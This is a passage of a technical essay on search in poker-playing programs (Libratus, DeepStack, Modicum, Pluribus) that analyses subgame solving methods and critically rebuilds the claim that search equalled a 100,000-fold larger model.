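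For years, programs that solved subgames during play used unsafe methods because safe ones did worse in matches, which Brown and Sandholm attribute to the safe methods being too cautious. The fixed payoffs were upper limits on what each hand could earn. Libratus replaced them with estimates of what each hand would earn against the best strategy available in the subgame. This gives up the guarantee of never doing worse than the blueprint, but if no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level that changes within the subgames could achieve. The estimates can be good even when the blueprint is not. In a shortened form of hold'em, an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game produced a strategy that an opponent could beat by 112 mbb, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb, close to the true value of about 37.

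The two researchers compared these methods on shortened games in which exploitability can be computed exactly. Flop hold'em ends after the betting on the flop, and turn hold'em ends one round later. The table shows results for the finest abstraction of each game, with 30,000 buckets for flop hold'em and 20,000 for turn hold'em.

| Method | Small flop hold'em (mbb) | Large flop hold'em (mbb) | Turn hold'em (mbb) |
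|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 9.13 | 41.41 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.55 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving, original method | 5.41 | 23.11 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.34 | 19.50 | 234.4 |
| Reach with estimates, allowing for errors in them | 2.26 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

In large flop hold'em, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41.41 to 396.8 mbb per hand. Search can therefore make a policy much worse, even when it represents the game in more detail than the policy did. The effect is also hard to predict. Unsafe solving was the best method in the small game, and in the large game it cut exploitability by about three quarters when the blueprint was coarser, with 2,000 buckets. Ganzfried describes a weakness that may be relevant. If the blueprint concentrates on a few hands, an unsafe solver acts as though the opponent knows almost exactly what the program holds.

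Every safe method in the table improved on the blueprint in all three games. The plot of exploitability against the number of buckets is also the poker evidence for the claim that search helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger.

### Solving again after each bet

Libratus followed its blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the turn onwards, or earlier if no further bets were possible, its second module solved all the rest of the hand in real time, without grouping cards into buckets. Whenever the opponent then bet an amount outside the abstraction, Libratus solved a new subgame that included that exact bet. Brown and Sandholm call this *nested subgame solving*.

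They tested nested solving on a version of flop hold'em with bets of half, three quarters and all of the pot. One player's abstraction left out the three-quarter bet. When that player treated the missing bet as a nearby size, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand. With nested safe solving, exploitability fell to 119 mbb. Nested unsafe solving did nearly as well, at 148 mbb, so most of the gain came from responding to the actual bet.

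Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, when it first reached the turn, because this needed less stored information and often worked well in practice. It used safe solving after that. It also randomly varied its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, which forced opponents to keep adjusting.

Brown and Sandholm also measured the gain from search in the full game by testing the same blueprint with and without search. The opponent was Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

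| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its least likely actions in the last two rounds | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction | +59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | +63 ± 28 |

Nested solving improved the result by 71 mbb per hand, with an error of about 32 if the two matches were independent. This is a large gain for these programs, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24 mbb. Compared with the second version, which only drops unlikely actions, nested solving added 45 mbb, with an error of about 35, so some of the improvement did not require search. In the third row, Libratus won by almost as much using only bets that its opponent did not have to round, so the gain did not come mainly from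 Baby Tartanian8's rounding errors.

The test may understate the value of search against people. Baby Tartanian8 plays a fixed strategy, while professionals adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so lower exploitability is worth more against professionals.

### New computation between sessions

Libratus's third module extended the blueprint during the match. At the end of each day, it chose three bet sizes based on how often the professionals had used them in the first betting round and how far they were from the sizes in the abstraction. It computed responses to them overnight. If a response was accurate enough by morning, Libratus added it to the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm aimed mainly to close gaps that any opponent could use, and made little attempt to exploit these players' mistakes.

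This new computation between sessions changed the stored strategy. The final score therefore combines the effect of search with that of a blueprint that improved over the 20 days, and does not isolate how much search adds to fixed weights.

### From Claudico's loss to Libratus's win

Carnegie Mellon had staged a similar match in 2015, and Claudico lost it. In *Strategic Games*, a Stanford lecture on game-playing AI, Brown contrasts the two matches and says the earlier programs acted almost instantly, from a lookup table. Claudico was a partial exception because it solved the river in real time. Doug Polk, one of the professionals who beat it, told Ganzfried that the river was the strongest part of its play. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), its solver was of the unsafe kind.

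| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands played | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Professionals | Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li, Doug Polk | Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McCauley |
| Result in big blinds per 100 hands | Lost 9.16 | Won 14.7 |
| Statistical significance | Above 90%, below 95% | 99.98% |
| Computation in advance | 961 cores for several months | About 3 million core-hours |
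| Solving during play | River only, unsafe | Turn and river, nested, mostly safe |
| Cards in the solved part | Grouped into buckets | Each hand separate |
| Changes during the match | Largest river bets removed | New responses added overnight |

The two results differ by about 24 big blinds per 100 hands, or 239 mbb per hand. Search can't be credited with all of this difference. Claudico already did some real-time solving, so the matches compare a little of it with much more. Libratus also had a more detailed blueprint, with no buckets on the flop, and a faster method for computing it. Two of the four opponents were different. The Claudico result was also uncertain, even though the organizers had dealt the same cards twice with the sides reversed to reduce luck.

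More computation before play probably explains little of the improvement. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* puts Libratus's training at 3 million core-hours, which cost about $100,000. Claudico's 961 cores would have used about 2.1 million core-hours in three months and 2.8 million in four. These budgets are similar, though the comparison is rough because the processors were different. The larger change was during play, when Libratus ran on 1,200 CPU cores. Libratus used the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's Bridges computer both to compute its strategy and to play, according to the center's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

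Libratus also beat each of the four professionals individually. The significance figure treats all hands as independent, which is not strictly correct because both sides adapted during the match. This hardly affects the conclusion that Libratus was the stronger player, because it won by an average of 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands.

In the Stanford lecture, Brown explains why poker researchers had paid so little attention to search. Search made experiments slow and expensive, and the annual competition between programs limited the computation they could use during play. The main reason, in Brown's view, was that nobody expected search to make such a large difference.

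### DeepStack's independent result

A group led from the University of Alberta reached a similar result with a different design at about the same time. Their program, DeepStack, solves the game again from the current situation at each decision, without a blueprint. It then chooses an action and discards the rest of the solution. Between decisions it keeps only two lists. The first gives the probability that it would hold each possible hand, and the second gives a limit on what each of the opponent's hands can be worth. The second list serves the same purpose as the fixed payoffs in safe subgame solving.

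Before the turn, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round and uses neural networks to estimate what follows. These networks take the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and return a value for every hand each player might hold, whereas a value network for Go returns a single number. Coin Toss illustrates why they need those probabilities.

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the networks' errors are below ε and each solution uses T rounds of regret minimization, exploitability is less than

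k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee does not cover DeepStack as it actually played, because it considered only a few bet sizes at each step to save time. With this restriction, it could solve each situation in under five seconds on a single graphics card. Producing training examples for the networks took about 175 core-years, or 1.5 million core-hours, plus half a year on one graphics processor.

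In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won 492 mbb per hand, or 486 ± 40 after a correction for luck. Eleven players completed all 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Its winning margin was more than three times that of Libratus, but Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game and that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs.

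*Local best response* is a separate test of how exploitable a program is. It uses the program's action probabilities to infer which hands the program may hold, then picks the most profitable action, assuming that nobody will bet again. Its winnings are a lower limit on the program's exploitability. It won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb per hand against three abstraction-based programs from the annual competition, but lost at least 350 against DeepStack. This does not prove that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, because a more sophisticated opponent might find weaknesses that this method misses.

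The same test suggests that rounding bets was a major weakness of the older approach. Moravčík and colleagues also built a program that had no card buckets but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. Local best response could not beat this program with those sizes, but won 2,403 mbb per hand with other sizes.

DeepStack's networks did not change during its match, so its result shows more clearly than Libratus's what a system can do with fixed weights and search. The result does not show how much of DeepStack's strength came from search, because DeepStack cannot play without it. Its networks estimate the values of hands and do not choose actions.

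## The claim that search was worth a 100,000-fold larger model

Noam Brown, who now works at OpenAI, has often said that search improved a poker program as much as making its model 100,000 times larger would have. He uses the figure to argue that language models should also use more computation on each answer. The figure is a training-equivalent factor, and it depends on extending a line far beyond the measured data.

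The claim has several versions. In the Stanford lecture, the poker version concerns only the size of the model. In *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a TED talk recorded on October 22, 2024, Brown included training too. According to VoiceTube's transcript, he said that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand of poker gave the same improvement as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. If these were two separate factors, the training computation could rise by a factor of ten billion. Brown then repeated the claim with a single factor of 100,000 for size and training together. VentureBeat reported the talk under a headline about 100,000 times more data. In their notes to *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview with Brown, Latent Space's hosts put the factor at 1,000 to 10,000.

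The 2026 version is more cautious. Brown's slides for a guest lecture at Stanford, *RL for LLMs*, present results from "a medium-sized poker game" and compare AlphaGo Zero with and without search, but the text of the slides gives no multiplier. Liu's notes on the lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, mention large gains from planning in both games but don't give a multiplier either.

### Rebuilding the poker figure

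In the Stanford lecture, Brown explains the calculation with a plot of exploitability against the number of buckets in the blueprint, with one line for the blueprint alone and another for the blueprint with search. Using 100 times more buckets cuts the blueprint's exploitability by about half, while adding search cuts it by a factor of about seven. Brown then extends the line without search until it reaches the level with search, and gets a factor of about 100,000 in the number of buckets.

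These rounded numbers imply a factor larger than 100,000. A sevenfold cut equals 2.8 halvings, and if each halving takes 100 times as many buckets, the full cut takes about 400,000 times as many. A factor of 100,000 corresponds to 2.5 halvings, or a cut of about 5.7-fold.

The 2026 slides cite only one source for the poker result, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, the 2017 paper that compared search methods on shortened forms of hold'em. Only one of its three main test games, turn hold'em, fits the lecture's description. In that game, increasing the number of buckets from 200 to 20,000 cut the blueprint's exploitability by almost half, from 684.6 to 345.5 mbb per hand. In the two versions of flop hold'em, using 150 times as many buckets cut it about sevenfold in one and tenfold in the other.

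The plot therefore probably shows turn hold'em, although the best search method in the paper's table cuts exploitability five- to sixfold in that game, less than the sevenfold in the lecture. Brown may have rounded generously or plotted a different run. An earlier version of the paper had been online since 2016.

To extend the line, assume that exploitability follows a power law, so that every tenfold increase in buckets divides it by the same amount. If E is the exploitability and B the number of buckets, then

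E(B) = E(B₀) · (B/B₀)^(−α), with α = log(684.6/345.5)/log(100) ≈ 0.148.

If search reduces exploitability by a factor of r, the blueprint would need r^(1/α) ≈ r^6.7 times as many buckets to achieve the same reduction without search. The table applies this formula to the paper's results for turn hold'em.

| Buckets in the blueprint | Blueprint alone (mbb) | With the best search method (mbb) | Cut from search | Factor needed to match it | Total buckets this implies |
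|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 | 6.0 times | 182,000 | 36 million |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.24 | 5.6 times | 108,000 | 215 million |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.68 | 4.9 times | 44,000 | 875 million |

The middle row comes very close to Brown's number, which makes it likely that the figure came from these data or similar ones.

### How much the answer depends on the line

Because the exponent is 6.7, a search that cut exploitability sevenfold instead of fivefold would seem to be worth almost ten times as many buckets. The result is just as sensitive to the slope, which was steeper between 200 and 2,000 buckets than between 2,000 and 20,000. For the 20,000-bucket blueprint, using only the earlier slope lowers the factor from 44,000 to about 13,000, while using only the later slope raises it to about 220,000.

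The choice of scale has an even larger effect. If buckets are plotted on a logarithmic scale but exploitability on an ordinary one, a straight line through the same data gives a factor of only about 42 for the 20,000-bucket blueprint. That line does not fit well either, because it implies perfect play at about 2 million buckets, although the measured gains were already slowing. Three points are too few to determine which curve is right.

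The factor also depends on the search method. The methods below all search the same game from the same blueprints, and the same power law converts their results into buckets.

| Search method in turn hold'em | Factor at 200 buckets | Factor at 2,000 buckets | Factor at 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe method | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Reach with Maxmargin, fully safe | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| Unsafe solving | 71,000 | 87,000 | 20,000 |
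| Best method | 182,000 | 108,000 | 44,000 |

The fully safe methods helped only as much as using 8 to 25 times as many buckets. The best method gives up their guarantee. In theory, the program should also divide what the opponent gave up earlier in the hand among all the subgames that could follow, since each of them might use it, but the best method gives each subgame a much larger share. Brown and Sandholm found that this usually helped, but in one test, multiplying the amount by 100,000 made the result worse than ignoring it altogether.

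### Flop hold'em gives a factor of about 100

The same paper's results allow a comparison without extrapolation. In both versions of flop hold'em, the search method that did best in turn hold'em brought a 200-bucket blueprint to a level that a larger blueprint reached without search.

| Game | Blueprint alone, 200 buckets (mbb) | Blueprint alone, 2,000 buckets (mbb) | Blueprint alone, 30,000 buckets (mbb) | Search from 200 buckets (mbb) | Buckets needed to match search | Factor |
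|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.69 | 37.37 | 9.13 | 9.56 | about 27,000 | about 140 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.41 | 49.13 | about 21,000 | about 110 |

Starting from 200 buckets, search cut exploitability 5.8 times in large flop hold'em and 6.0 times in turn hold'em. Yet search was equivalent to a model about 110 times larger in flop hold'em and 182,000 times larger in turn hold'em. Almost all of this difference arises because extra buckets improved the blueprint much faster in flop hold'em. A factor of 100,000 therefore reflects the small benefit of larger blueprints at least as much as the benefit of search.

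The flop games can also be used to test the extrapolation. Suppose Brown and Sandholm had tested only 200 and 2,000 buckets in large flop hold'em. A power law through those two points predicts that matching search would take about 1,750 times as many buckets as the smallest blueprint had, but the true figure is about 110. In small flop hold'em, the prediction would be about 380 times, but the true figure is about 140. Both predictions are too high because the blueprint improved faster once it had more buckets.

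Turn hold'em probably behaves similarly, since its blueprints were much coarser. Even 20,000 buckets amount to only 0.04% of the distinct situations on the turn, whereas 30,000 buckets amount to 2.3% of those on the flop. The turn hold'em measurements may stop before the steep part of the line begins.

### The line runs past the end of the game

Turn hold'em has 55,190,538 distinct situations on the turn for each sequence of bets, so a blueprint with that many buckets would no longer simplify the game. Multiplying 20,000 buckets by 100,000 gives 2 billion buckets, about 36 times the number of situations.

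With 55 million buckets, every situation would have its own bucket, so exploitability would be zero apart from any error left because the solving algorithm stopped early. The power law still predicts about 107 mbb per hand at that size, so the line must bend down sharply before then. For the 20,000-bucket blueprint, the factor cannot exceed about 2,760, because that many times more buckets would already cover every situation separately. The limits are about 27,600 for the 2,000-bucket blueprint and 276,000 for the 200-bucket one, so a factor of 100,000 is possible only for the 200-bucket blueprint.

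The shape of the curve between 20,000 and 55 million buckets determines how far the true factor lies below these limits. As a rough guess, exploitability might fall linearly with the logarithm of the number of buckets, from 345.5 to zero over that range. Search would then be worth about 550 times as many buckets, which is still a very large gain but far less than 100,000.

A complete strategy for the unsimplified turn game also takes only 35 GB, which fits in the memory of a single server. Full no-limit hold'em is much larger, but the claim still fails there if taken literally. Libratus already used 1.25 million buckets for the 2.4 billion possible hands on the river, so the number of buckets could grow at most about 1,900-fold. Adding more bet sizes would also enlarge the blueprint, but Brown's plot does not measure the effect of doing so.

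A weaker claim holds without extrapolation. In turn hold'em, the 200-bucket blueprint with search had an exploitability of 113.3 mbb, about a third of the 20,000-bucket blueprint's without search. Adding search to the 200-bucket blueprint therefore lowered exploitability more than using 100 times as many buckets did. Brown says in the Stanford lecture that increasing model size 100-fold had taken the first three or four years of a PhD, so search gave a larger improvement than those years of work.

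This is partly because the game has 1,755 essentially different flops, with about 730 distinct situations each. A blueprint with 30,000 buckets must cover all the flops, which leaves only about 17 buckets for each. A program that searches after the flop needs to solve only the one on the table, so it can treat all 730 situations separately.

### Buckets and exploitability as measures

Brown compares buckets to the parameters of a neural network. Both describe the model's size, which is different from the compute needed to train it. In poker, that compute also depends on how many simulations the program needs to fill its table, and therefore on the algorithm.

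Brown gives an extreme example in the slides for *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. A common form of regret minimization starts by trying all three equally often and averages about −333,333. Compared with that average, the actions paying 0 and 1 look almost equally excellent, so the algorithm needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the better one. A version that gives later iterations more weight needs only 970, so the amount of computation differs by a factor of nearly 500 even though the game and the table are the same.

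Training costs have varied just as widely. Libratus took about $100,000 of computation to train, while Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's later program for six-player poker, took less than $150, even though its game is larger. So even if a program did need 100,000 times as many buckets, training it could cost more or less than 100,000 times as much, contrary to what the TED talk suggests.

The claim also leaves out the computation that search requires. In the TED talk, Brown says the 2015 program took about 10 milliseconds per decision. Twenty seconds is 2,000 times as long, and the computation could have grown by far more than that if the search also used more processors. The 2017 paper reports no thinking times for its experiments, so the 20 seconds must come from somewhere else. A program that plays only a few thousand hands can easily use this much computation per decision, but one that plays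 billions might do better with a larger blueprint.

Exploitability also does not measure winnings against people. Brown points out in the Latent Space interview that equilibrium play wins less from weak players than a strategy that targets their mistakes. A program could therefore become far less exploitable and still win no more money from a particular opponent.

The factor of 100,000 also rests on ratios, which don't show the absolute size of the improvement. Search cut exploitability about fivefold for the finest blueprints in both turn hold'em and small flop hold'em. This removed 275 mbb per hand of possible losses in turn hold'em, more than five times the 50 mbb that professionals aim to win, but only 7 mbb in small flop hold'em. Libratus's gain of 71 mbb per hand against Baby Tartanian8 in the full game is better evidence of what search adds against an actual opponent, but nobody tested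 how many more buckets the blueprint would have needed for the same gain.

### The Go version

In the Stanford lecture, Brown derives the same number for Go in a different way. Brown starts from the rating of AlphaGo Zero's network without search, roughly 3,000, and that of the full program, which Silver and colleagues put at 5,185. Brown's rule of thumb is that gaining 120 Elo points requires doubling either model size and training or the amount of search. A gap of about 2,000 points then takes about 17 doublings, and 2^17 is 131,072.

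Rounding the gap changes the estimated factor substantially. A gap of exactly 2,000 points gives a factor of 104,000, while the measured gap of 2,130 gives 220,000. The lecture also describes the gap as running from 3,000 to 5,200, or 2,200 points, which would give 330,000.

These factors resemble the odds of 211,000 to 1 that the ratings imply between the two players because 120 Elo points correspond almost exactly to odds of two to one. Under the rule of thumb, doubling the training therefore doubles the odds of winning, and the factor for any rating gap roughly equals the odds. The Go figure restates the rating gap in different units, so it is no more certain than those odds.

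The next table shows how the factor changes with the assumed slope. The last column gives the factor if the tournament overstated the gap by 400 points.

| Elo points per doubling of model and training | Factor for a gap of 2,130 points | Factor for a gap of 1,730 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 million | 3.2 million |
| 100 | 2.6 million | 160,000 |
| 120 | 220,000 | 22,000 |
| 150 | 19,000 | 3,000 |
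| 200 | 1,600 | 400 |

A slope of 120 is a reasonable guess and close to the rate later measured in the board game Hex. But the lecture includes no measurement of the slope for AlphaGo Zero, and slopes vary widely between systems. Alsakka's small chess network, for example, gained only about 30 points for each doubling of its training data.

The rule does not fit AlphaGo Zero's own search very well either. Five seconds allowed roughly 20,000 simulations per move, or about 14 doublings from a single evaluation. At 120 points each, search should have added about 1,700 points, but it added 2,130, or about 150 per doubling. KataGo gained about 200 per doubling over a similar range. If extra training also brought 150 points per doubling, AlphaGo Zero's search would have been worth about 20,000 times as much training. Search could gain more per doubling than training does, which would make the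 factor larger, but showing this would require measuring training separately.

The Go calculation also assumes that the slope stays constant for 17 doublings, which is far beyond anything tested. The extrapolation does not contradict itself, because Go, unlike turn hold'em, has no known point at which the model would run out of situations to distinguish. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, and training 100,000 times as long on the same hardware would take about 11,000 years. Brown accepts in the lecture that enough scaling would eventually make up for the missing search, and he uses the number to show how impractical that would be.

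Most of the extra computation used to scale up AlphaGo Zero's training would go into search during practice games. The Go figure therefore compares search during play with 100,000 times more training that itself depends on search.

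## Six-player poker: Pluribus

Libratus searched to the end of the hand, so it could usually start only on the turn, when few enough cards and bets remained. With six players, there are many more possible continuations, and to search earlier, a program has to stop partway and estimate what the rest of the hand is worth. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm completed in 2019, searches this way and beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

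### Why a poker position has no single value

A chess program can stop searching after ten moves and assign a number to each position it has reached. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret until player 2 has chosen. The winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

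Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will then play the equilibrium. Rock loses 1 point 40% of the time and wins 2 points 20% of the time, so it averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero, so the search may settle on always playing rock. But these averages are correct only if player 2 keeps playing the equilibrium. If player 2 switches to paper, player 1 loses every round.

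DeepStack avoided this problem by making each value depend on the probabilities of the hidden hands. For the variant game, Brown calculates in the thesis slides that if player 1 chooses rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, player 1 can expect −0.6 points, because player 2 will answer with paper. Learning such values takes a lot of computation, since a network has to cover every combination of probabilities that might arise.

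### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues found a remedy that needs less computation. The program first prepares several *continuation strategies*, each a complete way for the opponent to play the rest of the game. It then estimates the value of every position at the depth limit, where the search stops, against each of these strategies. During the search, the opponent picks one of the strategies as a final move, and the program solves the game with this move included. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions that look the same to them, because they cannot act on cards they have not seen.

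The table applies this to the variant of rock-paper-scissors. Here r, p and s are player 1's probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors.

| Continuations available to player 2 | Strategies the search accepts for player 1 | Worst accepted strategy | Its loss per round to the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium only | Any | Always scissors | 2 |
| Equilibrium, always paper | r ≤ 2s | Always scissors | 2 |
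| Equilibrium, always paper, always rock | r ≤ 2s ≤ p | Always paper | 2 |
| Equilibrium and all three single signs | r = p = 2s | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0 |

Adding "always paper" stops player 1 from always choosing rock, but player 1 can still choose other bad strategies until the list covers all three moves. Brown and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, any solution of the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full game if there are enough continuations and their values are correct.

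Poker has far too many continuations to list, but even a few can be combined in many ways. An opponent who chooses among ten continuations separately in each of 100 distinguishable situations has 10^100 possible combinations.

One way to produce continuations is to distort the blueprint. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, multiplying the folding probability by five and rescaling the total to 100% gives a strategy that folds 36% of the time. Doing the same for calling gives a strategy that calls 88% of the time, and for raising, one that raises 68% of the time. Another way is to solve the shortened game with the blueprint as the only continuation, compute the opponent's best reply to that solution, add the reply to the list of continuations and repeat.

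### The 2018 experiments

Brown and colleagues first tested the method on flop hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability. One player opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the other player's abstraction. With a single value per position, searching for a reply left the program more exploitable than rounding the bet to a nearby size. With more values, search became clearly better than rounding. At 16 values, it did almost as well as a program whose abstraction had included the bet from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have required solving a problem about 10,000 times larger and produced only a slightly better strategy.

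They then built Modicum, which plays full two-player no-limit hold'em on a 4-core CPU with 16 GB of memory. Before the flop and on the flop, it searches to the end of the current betting round. On the turn and river, it searches to the end of the hand. Its opponents were Baby Tartanian8, which Libratus had also played, and Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Both opponents play from stored tables without search.

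| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand, with 95% confidence interval) | Against Slumbot (mbb per hand, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Search improved the result by 63 mbb per hand against Baby Tartanian8 and by 22 against Slumbot, with errors of about 14 and 12 if the matches were independent. The gain against Baby Tartanian8 is close to the 71 mbb that search added to Libratus against the same opponent. Search with only one value per position produced most of the gain. These matches probably understate the benefit of using several values, because neither opponent could adapt to an unbalanced strategy.

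These matches also give a rough training-equivalent factor without extrapolation. Modicum's blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8 and 250,000 for Slumbot. Search therefore made up for a roughly 2,900-fold gap in training computation against Baby Tartanian8 and a 360-fold gap against Slumbot. But these are comparisons between different programs, and the extra computation had improved play surprisingly little. Even without search, Modicum lost to Slumbot by only 11 mbb per hand.

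Modicum's search used little computation. It took about 20 seconds for an entire hand, or at most 80 core-seconds. At that rate, Modicum would have to play about 90 million hands for its search to use as much computation as Baby Tartanian8's training.

The quality of the values also mattered. Modicum estimated them on the flop by playing out hands with the stored strategies. When Brown and colleagues used a small neural network instead, the program lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* criticizes the original method because it has very limited guarantees and researchers have to construct it by hand for each game.

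### How Pluribus plays

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, at a cost of about $144 at cloud prices. Like Libratus's blueprint, it came from regret minimization in self-play, but it was much coarser, with only 200 buckets in each round after the first. Libratus had 1.25 million on the river alone. On the flop, each of Pluribus's buckets covered an average of about 6,400 different situations.

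Pluribus uses this blueprint directly only before the flop, where it is detailed enough to treat every distinct starting hand separately.

| Betting round | Source of the decision | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | Blueprint, except after an unusual raise with at most four players left | End of the round |
| Flop, more than two players | Search | Start of the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first |
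| Flop, two players | Search | End of the hand |
| Turn and river | Search | End of the hand |

A raise is unusual if it differs by more than $100 (one big blind) from every size in the blueprint. In other cases before the flop, Pluribus rounds the raise to a nearby size.

Each search starts from the beginning of the current betting round. Pluribus keeps a probability for each player's 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and updates these probabilities as the hand proceeds. It then computes a strategy for all its own possible hands, not just the one it has, so that its bets do not reveal its cards. The search uses no buckets in the current round and 500 in each later round. If an opponent bets an amount that the search left out, Pluribus adds that bet and solves again, which is a form of nested subgame solving.

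At the depth limit of Pluribus's search, every remaining player, including the searcher, chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. In Modicum, only the opponent had this choice, which made Modicum's own play too defensive.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in the paper's supplement that Pluribus uses unsafe search, which made the search about four times faster. Starting from the beginning of the round makes this less risky, because the search then allows for opponents having changed their strategy at any point in that round.

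Pluribus ran on two processors with 28 cores in total and less than 128 GB of memory. A single search took between 1 and 33 seconds.

### The matches against professionals

In the main match, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time. The 13 professionals who took part included all four who had lost to Libratus. In a second format, a single professional played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because they had no information about who their opponents were and did not adapt to them.

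Facebook AI (2019) also reports a match that finished too late for the paper, against Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker. The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if Pluribus were only breaking even. For the Loeliger match, this probability follows from the published win rate and error.

| Format | Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's advantage (mbb per hand) | Standard error | Probability |
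|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 13 in rotation | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One human, five copies | Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| One human, five copies | Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| One human, five copies | Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| One human, five copies | Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 |

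A standard error is about half the ± margin of the 95% intervals given for Libratus. Expressed as a 95% interval, Pluribus's win rate in the main match was 48 ± 49 mbb per hand, which just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm call the result significant because they used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning. The evidence that it beat this group is good but much weaker than for Libratus, and Loeliger's result is compatible with a tie.

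Even these standard errors depend on AIVAT, a method that corrects for luck. When Pluribus receives a strong hand, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of what that luck was worth. It makes similar corrections for the shared cards and for Pluribus's own random choices. The corrections average zero over the possible outcomes, so a poor estimate makes the result noisier but does not bias it. AIVAT reduced the variance about ninefold. Without it, the standard error in the main match would have been around 75 mbb, too large to distinguish a win of 48 mbb from luck.

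The correction works poorly for individual humans, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each action. The professional who played the most hands won 142 mbb per hand after a simpler correction, with a standard error of 86. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned. Including these would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb per hand, which probably explains why Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021 instead of 0.028.

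Pluribus kept the same blueprint throughout the main match, whereas Libratus added to its blueprint overnight. Before that match, according to a press account quoted in gwern's *Pluribus*, Elias found weaknesses in an earlier version, including too much bluffing, and the researchers modified and retrained it.

### Why there is no equilibrium guarantee

An equilibrium strategy protects a player in two-player zero-sum games, but that protection disappears with three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose $2. Everyone choosing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. A player who follows the heads equilibrium while the others choose tails loses $2 per round, and choosing at random only reduces the average loss to $1.

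Regret minimization is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in such games. It does guarantee that a player's average result during training approaches what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents, which for Pluribus were copies of itself. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), which covers three-player poker, notes that after bucketing, even this guarantee applies only to the simplified game.

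Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat elite professionals consistently, without claiming to approximate an equilibrium. Poker may suit this approach better than many other multiplayer games because most players fold early, often leaving only two or three in the later rounds, and because the rules forbid collusion. Facebook AI acknowledges that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple games that require coordination.

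The paper also cites Pluribus's steady results as evidence that the professionals found no weaknesses to exploit. This evidence is weak because an average day had about 830 hands and a standard error near 90 mbb, so gradual improvement by the professionals would have been hard to detect.

### No published test of the blueprint alone

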